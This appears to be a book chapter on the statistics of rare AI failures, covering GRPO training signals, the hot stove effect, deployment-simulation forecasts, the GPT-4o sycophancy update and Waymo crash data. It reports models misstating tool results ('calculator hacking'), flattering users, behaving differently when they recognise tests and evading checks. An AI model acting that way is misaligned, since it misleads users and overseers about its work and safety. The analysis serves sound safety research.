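Language models meet the same obstacle when developers train them on tasks with answers that software can check, such as mathematics. One widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each a score called an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

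Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. In the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) explains that comparing answers to the same prompt cancels out the prompt's difficulty. But if every answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group gives no gradient. In one of Verma's early runs, the task was so hard for the model that the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps.

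Rare failures cause the same problem in a model that nearly always succeeds. If each answer independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, 98.4 per cent of groups of 16 answers contain no failure (0.999¹⁶). The table shows how the number of useful groups falls in a training batch of 512 prompts with 16 answers each.

| Failure rate | Groups with no failure, per cent | Groups with both successes and failures, out of 512 |
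|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 18.5 | 417 |
| 1 per cent | 85.1 | 76 |
| 0.1 per cent | 98.4 | 8 |
| 0.01 per cent | 99.8 | 0.8 |

In this version of GRPO, a larger penalty does not compensate for the rarity of failures, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. In a group with one failure and 15 equally good answers, the failure has an advantage of −3.87 whether the penalty is 1 point or 1,000. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, preserves the size of the penalty, but a group without a failure still provides no training signal about failures.

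Real failures may be concentrated in a few prompts. If a model fails half the time on one prompt in 500 and never on the others, its overall failure rate is still 1 in 1,000. A batch of 512 prompts then contains only about one useful group, but that group will have about eight failures, enough for a clear comparison with its successes. A developer who knew which prompts produced the failures could include them in every batch.

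### Better prompts and partial credit

One remedy is to generate more groups than necessary and discard those whose answers are all right or all wrong. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, tested this while training a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics. This step raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, from 42 to 50 per cent. The researchers had already made four other changes, so the gain might have been different if they had made this one first.

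Discarding groups saves no time generating answers, as *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, because the model has already written them. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, filling a batch with 512 useful groups would take about 516,000 answers, compared with 8,192 if every group were useful. *DAPO* argues that the extra answers need not slow training much, since a few very long answers usually take up most of the generation time. This is plausible when perhaps half the groups are unanimous, but less so when 98 per cent are, as in this example.

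Newer methods try to choose useful prompts before the model writes anything. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* predicts the model's success rate on each prompt and keeps the prompts with intermediate predicted rates. *LEEPS* (2026) also selects some prompts because their usefulness is uncertain. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), GRESO uses past rewards to skip prompts that are likely to be uninformative.

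These filtering methods suit mathematics, where a model can learn little more from a prompt it always answers correctly. They could be harmful if the concern is rare failures. Sixteen faultless answers to a prompt are compatible with a failure rate as high as 17 per cent, so a filter that permanently dropped the prompt would cut off feedback on a serious problem. Prompts that look safe would need occasional retesting.

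None of this helps when the model never succeeds. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied that case with a small language model. They gave it a list of links that formed a star, with ten branches of ten points each, and asked it to find the path from the centre to a named endpoint. Plain reinforcement learning failed, as expected, and so did three methods designed to make better use of sparse rewards. Two of these gave credit for individual steps, and one encouraged varied answers.

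One of the methods judges a step by having the model continue from just before and just after it, then comparing how often the continuations succeed. If none succeeds, the step gets no credit, so this reward, which was meant to be denser, is also zero. Prakash and Buvanesh also had stronger models write the continuations. More than half the steps then got some credit with one of these models and about half with the other, but the model in training still failed and often filled its answers with repeated characters. All four methods worked on a much easier puzzle, which the model could solve about 20 per cent of the time before training.

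Mixing in an equal number of medium puzzles, with five branches of five points, did work on the hard puzzle. Very easy puzzles didn't help. When they had only two branches, the model learned to check two and stop. A mixture of all the difficulties also worked, so the researchers didn't have to guess the right level. This is good evidence that the choice of examples can matter more than the algorithm, though it comes from one small model and one artificial task.

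For rare failures, the equivalent would be harder prompts, on which the model fails often enough to learn from comparing its failures with its successes. Developers can look for these prompts by adversarial search, but the puzzle results suggest that not all of them will help. A model trained on crude provocations might learn to spot them and still fail in ordinary conversations.

Partial credit also makes it less likely that every answer in a group earns the same reward. Verma notes that two wrong answers can then earn different rewards, which gives the model something to learn from. But a finer reward offers more ways to score well without solving the task. For a rare harm, developers could penalise near misses, such as an attempt to delete the wrong file that a permission check blocks. They would have to know which events tend to precede the harm, and they might teach the model to avoid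 the check instead of the mistake.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a method called RL-ZVP, which uses the model's uncertainty about each word or part of a word to get a training signal even when every answer in a group receives the same reward. This lets training continue, but the model's uncertainty cannot replace information about a failure that never occurred.

A model can keep learning even when a high share of groups are unanimous. Verma nearly cancelled a run in which a 32-billion-parameter model earned no reward on 70 per cent of steps, but the model was learning steadily from the rest.

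### The hot stove effect

When penalties are rare, a program's own choices can keep it from getting the evidence it needs. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and never sits on any stove lid again, even a cold one.

Take a risky option that pays 1 point nine times in ten and loses 8 points otherwise. Its average is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1 points, so it is slightly better than a safe option that always pays zero. A learner starts with the risky option and quits for good as soon as its running average is negative. If the first loss comes on try *n*, the total is then (*n* − 1) − 8, which is negative whenever *n* is 8 or less. The chance of a loss in the first eight tries is

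1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57 per cent

At least 57 per cent of learners therefore abandon the better option. Many others quit later, after several losses close together, and in the long run eight in nine give it up. Each of them calculated the average correctly but stopped collecting evidence when it was misleadingly low. With full feedback, they would have kept seeing the risky option's results, and the average would eventually have settled near 0.1.

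A learner who overestimates an option, by contrast, keeps choosing it and so keeps receiving evidence about it, but the correction comes as a loss. An option that usually gives 1 point but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 2,000 has an average result of about −1 point. Yet a learner has an even chance of choosing it nearly 700 times before the first loss, and every result until then makes it look profitable. If the loss destroys the learner or kills someone, the correction comes too late to help.

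This process can produce opposite errors about the same event. Suppose many learners each try an action up to 100 times and stop if it causes harm, which it does on average once in 1,000 tries. About 90 per cent of them never see the harm and record a frequency of zero. The others record a frequency of at least 1 in 100, which is at least ten times the true rate. The average estimate is about five times the true rate, even though most estimates are too low.

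Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that many standard learning algorithms underestimate the average payoffs of their options. In one of their examples, a program tries each of two options once, then retries the one that did better, choosing the first if they tie. If both options pay 1 point half the time, the program's estimate of each is 0.44 on average instead of 0.50. A low first result tends to stand, while a high one usually leads to another trial, which lowers the estimate half the time.

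A learner can come to underestimate an option without giving it up altogether. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2020) considered a learner who sees two results from an option with a true average of zero, then takes ten more if the first two look good but only one more if they look bad. About 59 per cent of such learners end up with an average below zero. Bayesian learners who take full account of the sample size are right on average, but most of them also underestimate the option if they sample more after good results.

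Estimates can also be biased upward. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that this happens when testing stops because the results look good, or when only the option that did best is reported. A developer who ends testing after a run of good results could therefore overestimate a system's safety, even if the testing program itself tends to underestimate every option.

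Occasionally retrying the rejected option can correct the misjudgment, but only slowly. In the example with the 8-point loss, it takes about 2,900 tries for the risky option's average to be twice its standard error. If the learner chooses at random on 5 per cent of rounds, and half of those choices go to the risky option, that many tries take about 117,000 rounds. The learner would also keep trying options that really are terrible. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias against risky and new options, but also makes the learner persist longer with bad ones.

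### Forgetting a disaster that no longer happens

Avoiding a disaster can also make a program forget what it has correctly learned about it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this with DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate values. Once the program has learned to avoid the disaster, its new training data contain hardly any examples of it. The network uses the same adjustable numbers for all situations, so training on the safe ones can change its estimates for the dangerous ones. A program that kept a separate value for every situation would not forget in this way, but most practical problems have far too many situations for that.

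Programs like DQN train on a stored sample of past experience, but most keep only the recent part. Even a complete record would help little if the program sampled it evenly. If 100 disasters occurred in the first million steps and none since, then after 100 million steps a training batch of 32 examples has about a 1 in 31,000 chance of including one.

Lipton and colleagues built a simple game to show the result. A player moves left or right on a hill that slopes up to the right, earning more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. DQN soon learned to turn back near the edge, which is the solution, but with further training it began moving right from every position and fell. It also never stopped failing at a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a cart, even though a perfect solution exists. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit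 a few pedestrians periodically to remember to avoid them.

One remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the chance that a disaster will occur within a few steps. The program permanently stores the situations that came just before each disaster. Half the fear model's training examples come from this store and half from safe situations, however rare disasters have become. When the main network learns, it receives a penalty equal to the fear model's estimate multiplied by a chosen factor.

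With the fear model, falls stopped within 14 episodes in every run of the hill game. The program also scored higher in the Atari games *Asteroids* and *Seaquest*. It lost fewer lives in *Asteroids*, but in *Seaquest* it lost them about as often as before. In the pole exercise, storing only the last five steps before each fall sometimes failed because the warning came too late for the program to recover. Storing 20 steps gave an earlier warning.

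Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying disasters more often without a fear model, and found no improvement over DQN. The fear model's advantage seems to come from marking the approach to a disaster as dangerous. Developers must be able to recognise a disaster after it happens and decide how long before it the danger begins, and the program must experience some disasters first. The penalty does little harm if the best behaviour seldom comes close to danger, but it could discourage the program from doing a useful task that always involves some risk.

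### Learning only from the worst episodes

Another approach changes what the program is trained to maximise. Ordinarily, this is the average reward over all its attempts, or episodes. A common cautious alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst few per cent of episodes. If only the worst 5 per cent count, a disaster that occurs in 1 episode in 1,000 has 20 times its usual weight.

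This gives disasters more weight in training but doesn't produce more of them to learn from. In a batch of 1,000 episodes, the usual method learns only from the worst 50. There is still a 37 per cent chance that the batch contains no disaster, in which case the program learns from 50 ordinary bad results.

The method can also fail when disasters are too common. Suppose 10 per cent of episodes end in the same crash with the same loss. The worst 5 per cent are then all identical crashes, so the gradient is zero, much as it is in GRPO when every answer in a group gets the same reward. If the program found a way to avoid the crash, it would discard that episode because the result would fall outside the worst 5 per cent. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this "blindness to success" and shows that it can leave a program stuck with a bad strategy.

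*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a second objective that uses every episode, including the good ones. In tests where researchers could check whether the program was avoiding risk, this method needed fewer episodes than the usual one and sometimes succeeded where others failed. Developers using it don't need to describe the disaster in advance, but the disaster must lower the reward, because no choice of objective can distinguish a harmful answer from a good one that earns the same reward.

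### Making the rare event common in training

If developers know what the rare event is and how often it happens, they can train the program in a simulator where it happens much more often. They then use importance sampling, which reweights the results to recover the true average. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, developed a method for events that the program doesn't cause, such as a cable failure or a gust of wind. If an event has a true probability of ε and the simulator produces it with probability *s*, the weights are

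ε/*s* when the event occurs, and (1 − ε)/(1 − *s*) when it doesn't

If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000 but the simulator produces it half the time, each occurrence has a weight of 0.002 and each ordinary step a weight of 1.998. A thousand simulated steps then contain about 500 events instead of one, and the weighted average is still correct. The method adjusts the simulated rate as it learns, so that events responsible for more of the total gain or loss occur more often.

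Frank and colleagues first tested their method on small random systems in which a 1-in-1,000 event had a very large effect. They ran the standard method for 2,300 steps for every step of their own, which gave it a 90 per cent chance of encountering the event in each batch, but their method still made smaller errors. They then simulated a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities, where each link failed about once in four years. Their method raised the simulated failure rate to about once every 54 days per link. It quickly reached a stable estimate of the network's value, while the standard method's estimates fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same figure.

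These experiments estimated how well a fixed strategy would perform and did not search for a better one. The method also relies on developers supplying the true probability of the rare event. If the event is twice as common as they think, its estimated effect will be half what it should be, however many times they simulate it. Developers also can't directly increase the probability of a harmful reply from a language model, because the reply is the model's own action. They have to find prompts that make such replies more common, which is also how researchers use importance sampling to measure rare behaviour.

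Replay can supply rare examples without a simulator. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes a method that keeps sampling answers to a prompt until one is correct. If every answer is wrong, it replaces one with a correct answer that the model gave earlier. The group then contains both correct and incorrect answers, but this works only if the model has answered that prompt correctly before. Developers could store rare failures in the same way if they could reliably recognise them.

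Old answers also go out of date. GRPO assumes that the current model, or one very close to it, wrote the answers it trains on, and Verma warns that reusing answers from a much older version can corrupt training without any visible sign. Prompt Replay, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* describes, avoids this problem by storing useful prompts and having the current model answer them again. But when a failure is rare, the new answers may all be good, which again leaves training with no example of the failure.

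A program can learn about disasters in a simulator without causing real harm, but only if the simulator represents those disasters correctly. The Go-Explore researchers encountered an inaccurate simulation in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Losing a life carried no penalty, so one version of the program learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards, and it often reached the end of a level with no spare lives. A simulator bug, absent from the original game, then stopped it from advancing to the next level. The researchers avoided the bug by ending each attempt at the first death. They could identify the bug because they knew how the original game behaved, but developers who simulate a disaster that has never happened have no original to check against.

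## What feedback from deployed AI systems reveals about rare failures

Once an AI system is in public use, real failures occur, so its developers no longer have to simulate rare ones. A popular chatbot answers more messages in a day than any laboratory test could include. How much the developers learn depends on how many failures occur and whether they notice them.

### Rare per message but frequent in total

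If a chatbot handles two billion messages a day and one reply in 10 million contains a certain dangerous error, the error occurs 200 times a day. Developers could estimate its rate to within 10 per cent from the roughly 100 cases in half a day of traffic, if they could recognise them.

Nobody can read two billion messages a day, so the developers need an automatic detector. If it caught every real case but also wrongly flagged 1 harmless message in 10,000, it would raise about 200,000 false alarms a day, and only one alert in 1,000 would be real. A team that read 1,000 alerts a day could expect to find one of the roughly 200 real cases.

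A second check on the flagged messages would help. If it clears 99 per cent of the false alarms, about 2,000 remain, and one alert in 11 is real. If it also wrongly clears half the real cases, the proportion falls to one in 21, and the developers undercount the error by half without knowing it. The second check may also be less accurate on flagged messages than it is on average, because detectors tend to wrongly flag the same harmless messages.

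Heavy traffic does not solve the shortage of events described earlier when a failure is rare enough. An error with a probability of 1 in a trillion would occur about once in 500 days on the same service, so even a perfect detector would find almost nothing. The failures people fear most, such as a chatbot giving decisive help to someone planning a mass killing, may be this rare.

### How detector errors distort small rates

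In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 560,000 people. The company warned that small differences in measurement could change such figures considerably. A difference of 0.01 percentage points would change the estimate by about 80,000 people.

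If the detector wrongly flagged 1 user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms, leaving 160,000 real cases. If it raised no false alarms but missed half the real cases, the true number would be 1.1 million. The second estimate is seven times the first, although a detector with either fault would classify more than 99.9 per cent of users correctly.

Reviewers can estimate false alarms with fairly little effort by reading a few hundred flagged conversations. Missed cases are harder to estimate because they are scattered among the unflagged users. If the detector missed half the cases, reviewers who studied 10,000 unflagged users would find only about seven of them.

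These figures describe users in distress, not mistakes by the chatbot. To count mistakes, OpenAI also has to judge whether each reply was bad, which adds another source of error.

### Forecasting failures by replaying conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method OpenAI has tested for estimating a model's rate of bad replies before release. They take a random sample of recent conversations between ChatGPT users and an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or producing hateful content. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.

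The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were real conversations with the newest model, GPT-5.4, which they needed to check their forecasts for that model. They registered a first set of forecasts in March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results use the second set. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected errors in the figures for the two rival methods, which made their own method look less good.

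OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecasting error across several models was a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, this means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, with the rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2.

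| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that the first behaviour would triple. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had looked something up. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Chance can hardly explain the difference, since 200,000 replies would contain about three cases at the lower rate and 70 at the higher one. A forecast of no change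 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

The simulation was more accurate than that simple assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score, a version of the log score, was no better. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these changes, but they cannot tell beforehand which behaviours will change.

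The researchers also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in the rates of prohibited content over three releases, while the usual tests predicted seven. A collection of difficult prompts can show that a model sometimes fails, but not how often users send prompts like those.

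To find the cause of the large errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The simulated rates still differed from the real ones, so changes in what users asked could not be the main cause. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect that the software they used to generate the replies differed from the software that serves the public. They have since fixed this, but they won't know whether the fix was enough until they check the next forecasts.

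The "actual" rates are also estimates. The same automatic graders judged the simulated and real replies, so a grader's consistent mistakes will affect both rates without making them disagree. If a grader wrongly flags 3 replies in 100,000, those errors could account for most of the measured rate of unsafe help with self-harm, which was 3.7 in 100,000. For some behaviours, the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning, which may not always show what the model is doing.

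### The limits of a million conversations

OpenAI does not expect the method, as tested, to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. On the service with two billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would occur 10,000 times a day.

A larger simulation would lower the limit, but slowly. The chance that a million replies contain at least one case of a 1-in-10-million failure is

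1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5 per cent

By the rule of three, a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case requires about 30 million replies. Estimating the rate to within 10 per cent would take about a billion replies, and graders would have to find the roughly 100 real cases among them.

New kinds of failure are harder to rule out than familiar ones, because nobody has written instructions for grading them. Williams and colleagues searched the real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misalignment and found none. They assumed that their search would find any new type that appeared at least ten times. If so, GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have had a new failure more common than about 1 in 35,000. Among two billion messages a day, a slightly rarer one could still occur more than 50,000 times. The evidence for the assumption is thin. Their method would have found calculator hacking before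 the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, but that is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

Another advantage of replayed conversations over ordinary tests is that models seldom recognise them as tests. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test or from real use, it classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests. It correctly identified at least 98.9 per cent of traditional tests. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test could produce a long record of good results that is a poor guide to its behaviour in real use.

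The method is harder to apply to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by editing files, running programs or using online services. An unreleased model could do real damage if it repeated a past task on live systems, so the researchers had a second model imitate the systems' responses, using 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. At first, another model, given a real continuation and a simulated one, picked the wrong one as real 11.6 per cent of the time. When the imitator could consult the original files, past responses and read-only versions of network services, the figure rose to 49.5 per cent, close to chance. This is good evidence that the simulation is realistic in ordinary cases, but a rare failure may depend on an unusual response that the imitator has never encountered.

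Researchers outside OpenAI cannot replay its private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains volunteers' conversations with older models from 2023 and 2024. A sample of 100,000 conversations gave useful estimates for ordinary chat failures, but the errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours involving agents and tools as for the rest. The sample is less representative than OpenAI's own data. It is also less sensitive, because a behaviour must occur in at least about 3 in 100,000 conversations for the sample to have a 95 per cent chance of containing a case.

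### What user ratings measure

Many chatbots let users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which gives developers a lot of simple outcome feedback. But a rating shows whether the user liked the reply, which is not always a good guide to whether it did harm.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a widely used ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting such behaviour. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

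Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Most of the company's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

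Within two days of deployment, by Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It could act so quickly because the flattery was common enough for many people to notice and complain about. The company would have been much less likely to learn from complaints about a change that harmed one user in 100,000.

Even if users always disliked harmful replies, a rare harm would barely change their average ratings. Suppose an update raises the share of dangerous replies from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Users rate every reply, normally approving of 80 per cent but disapproving of every dangerous one. The extra dangerous replies would then lower the approval rate by about 0.007 percentage points. A test comparing the two versions would need about 250 million ratings of each for that drop to reach twice its standard error. A small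 improvement in ordinary replies would hide it.

Counting the dangerous replies directly is much more efficient. In 200,000 replies from each version, the developers could expect about 20 dangerous ones from the new version and two from the old. But they would have to know what to look for, and ratings are attractive partly because they don't require that.

Users can also rate a harmful reply highly, for example because it confirms their delusion. If training then rewards the model for those ratings, more feedback makes such replies more common. In response to the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and agreed to block releases based on testers' judgments, even when user data look favourable.

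### Driverless cars as the best case

Driverless cars offer far better conditions for learning from exposure. A serious crash is hard to overlook, the car's sensors record it, and American regulators require companies to report it. The companies also know how many miles their cars have driven, so anyone can calculate a crash rate.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or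 about 400 years for the same fleet.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since nearly reached the first of these targets. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver by September 2026. The table shows Waymo's comparison of its crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The last two columns are calculated from Waymo's figures using the formula for relative error given earlier.

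| Worst result of the crash | Reduction, per cent | Fewer crashes | Waymo crashes implied | Relative error of Waymo's rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82 | 841 | about 185 | 7 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82 | 357 | about 78 | 11 |
| Serious injury or death | 95 | 55 | about 3 | 58 |

The evidence for fewer injuries is strong. The figure for serious crashes rests on only about three events, but even that is convincing because human drivers would have had about 58. If that benchmark is right, three crashes are compatible with a true reduction of about 85 to 99 per cent.

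The human benchmark is less certain than the number of Waymo's own crashes. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises the human rate to account for them. In its data to March 2026, the adjusted human rate was 3.91 injury crashes per million miles, against 0.71 for Waymo. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.66, and Waymo's rate would be 73 per cent lower instead of 82 per cent. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious crashes. It does adjust the benchmarks for where in each city its cars drive, but not fully for other conditions such as the time of day.

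An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found similar results over about 50 million miles. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. The rate for crashes of all kinds was 68 per cent lower overall, but the difference ranged from 76 per cent lower in Phoenix to 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

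Deaths remain much harder to assess. Waymo combines them with serious injuries, so its headline results don't include a separate death rate. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 270 million miles of human driving would involve about three deaths. The chance of one death or none would be 21 per cent, so a record of one death would not show that the cars' death rate was below the national average. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would take about 33 times Waymo's present mileage, and more if its true death rate is lower than the human one.

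The national average is also the wrong comparison because it includes motorways and country roads. The human benchmarks Waymo uses exclude motorways, and the company advises against comparing its cars with national figures. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are also concerned that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Results from these roads may not hold elsewhere.

Injury crashes could help to estimate deaths, just as near misses help to estimate accidents, but only if a similar share of them are fatal. That share may differ for driverless cars because the mix of crashes has changed. In the data to March 2026, Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. If the remaining crashes are mostly mild, deaths may have fallen by more than injuries. Unusual situations may also cause a few very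 severe crashes that the record is too short to include.

### Failures nobody notices

An AI system's wrong answer often looks just like a right one. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief that cited six court cases invented by ChatGPT. An Air Canada chatbot told a passenger about a refund policy that did not exist. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, calls a failure silent if it is discovered only through an audit, complaint or manual review, often weeks or months later. Of 36 incidents with verifiable public records, 53 per cent were silent. The sample is small and cannot include undiscovered failures, so it does not show what share of all failures go unnoticed.

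Automatic monitoring also misses much of what people find. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Developers can use both sources to estimate how many failures neither has found. Suppose monitors find 100 cases of a failure and users report 50, including 10 that the monitors also found. The monitors found a fifth of the cases users reported. If the two sources are independent, the monitors probably found a fifth of all cases, so there are about 500 in total. If both tend to find the same obvious cases, the true number is higher.

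Good performance can make rare failures harder to detect. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that people rely more on a system after repeated satisfactory use, while severe failures are too rare to correct their trust. If one answer in 1,000 is seriously wrong, a user who checks every answer will find an error about once in 1,000 answers. If growing trust leads the user to check only one answer in 20, they will find an error about once in 20,000. The system then seems more reliable, so the user has reason to check even less. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how common the problem is.

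### Updates, copies and changing users

Developers replace models so often that the record of a rare failure may never become long enough to use. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. The conversations in the Deployment Simulation study came from four models in less than eight months, and the sample from GPT-5.1 covers only four weeks. At two billion messages a day, four weeks would bring 56 billion messages. A failure with a probability of 1 in 100 billion per message would have a 57 per cent chance of not occurring before the next model arrived.

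An old model's record is still somewhat useful, since a new model usually resembles the one before it. But between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked changed in frequency by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers therefore cannot just add the new model's messages to the old model's total. The same problem applies to Waymo's 270 million miles if the software changed during that time.

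Copies of the same system can also fail together. A software fault can affect every car in a fleet on the same day, whereas a human driver who falls asleep endangers only one car. Suppose a fleet has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fault that would cause 5,000 serious crashes. That risk adds an average of five serious crashes a year, more than Waymo's whole record contains, but in 999 years out of 1,000 it causes none. Adding cars to the fleet adds miles to the record but does little to reveal such a fault, because all the cars share the conditions of the same few years.

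The April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a shared failure of this sort, since it changed the model for everyone who used it. Developers can limit the damage by releasing an update to a small share of users first, but this would not have been enough with GPT-4o, because the first users liked the new version.

Users also change what they ask. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Some of this variation may have come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions during the same period. A model's failure rate therefore depends on both the model and its users, and either can change without the other.

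People who look for failures can change how often they occur overnight. Suppose a system handles 2 billion messages a day and normally gives a dangerous reply once in 10 million messages, or 200 times a day. Someone finds a wording that produces a dangerous reply half the time and posts it online, and 10,000 people each try it once the next day. They get about 5,000 dangerous replies, 25 times the usual daily number. Developers could not have predicted this increase from months of ordinary traffic, even though that traffic would have given them an accurate estimate of the earlier rate.

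### Incident records without exposure

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures from the public and the press. Like pilots' confidential reports, these collections can show that a type of failure occurs, but not how common it is. They also don't record how often people used the systems without trouble. If reports of a failure double in a year while use of the systems triples, the rate of reported failures has fallen by a third, but a reader who sees only the reports would think it had risen.

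The reports are also an uneven sample. Sidhu and colleagues note that some databases find incidents by monitoring the news. News outlets are more likely to cover a strange or shocking failure than a dull one, regardless of how much harm it caused, and may not cover harms spread thinly over many people at all.

The databases and reporting laws also differ in what they count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts near misses, while the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report only serious incidents that have caused harm. California's law covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody has been hurt. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for reporting near misses in AI.

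Even with an agreed definition, it is unclear how to count a failure that one model repeats for many people. The GPT-4o update could count as one incident, because it had a single cause, or as millions, because the model gave sycophantic replies in so many conversations. Developers could use a count of causes to estimate how often their release process fails, and a count of bad replies to estimate the risk to each user. Neither rate can be calculated from a database that mixes the two counts, even if the number of messages is known.

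## Estimating rare AI failures before they occur

Incident databases describe failures that have already happened. Developers would prefer to find the worst failures before release, but ordinary tests are too small for that. If a model passes all 1,000 prompts in a test, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 on its failure rate for such prompts. On a service with two billion messages a day, that rate could still mean six million failures a day.

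Passing a test doesn't show how close the model came to failing. Researchers have tried to get that information by estimating how likely each prompt is to cause a failure, by sampling from a version of the model that fails more often, or by searching for failures directly. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) describes this work as "still in its infancy".

### How likely each query is to cause a failure

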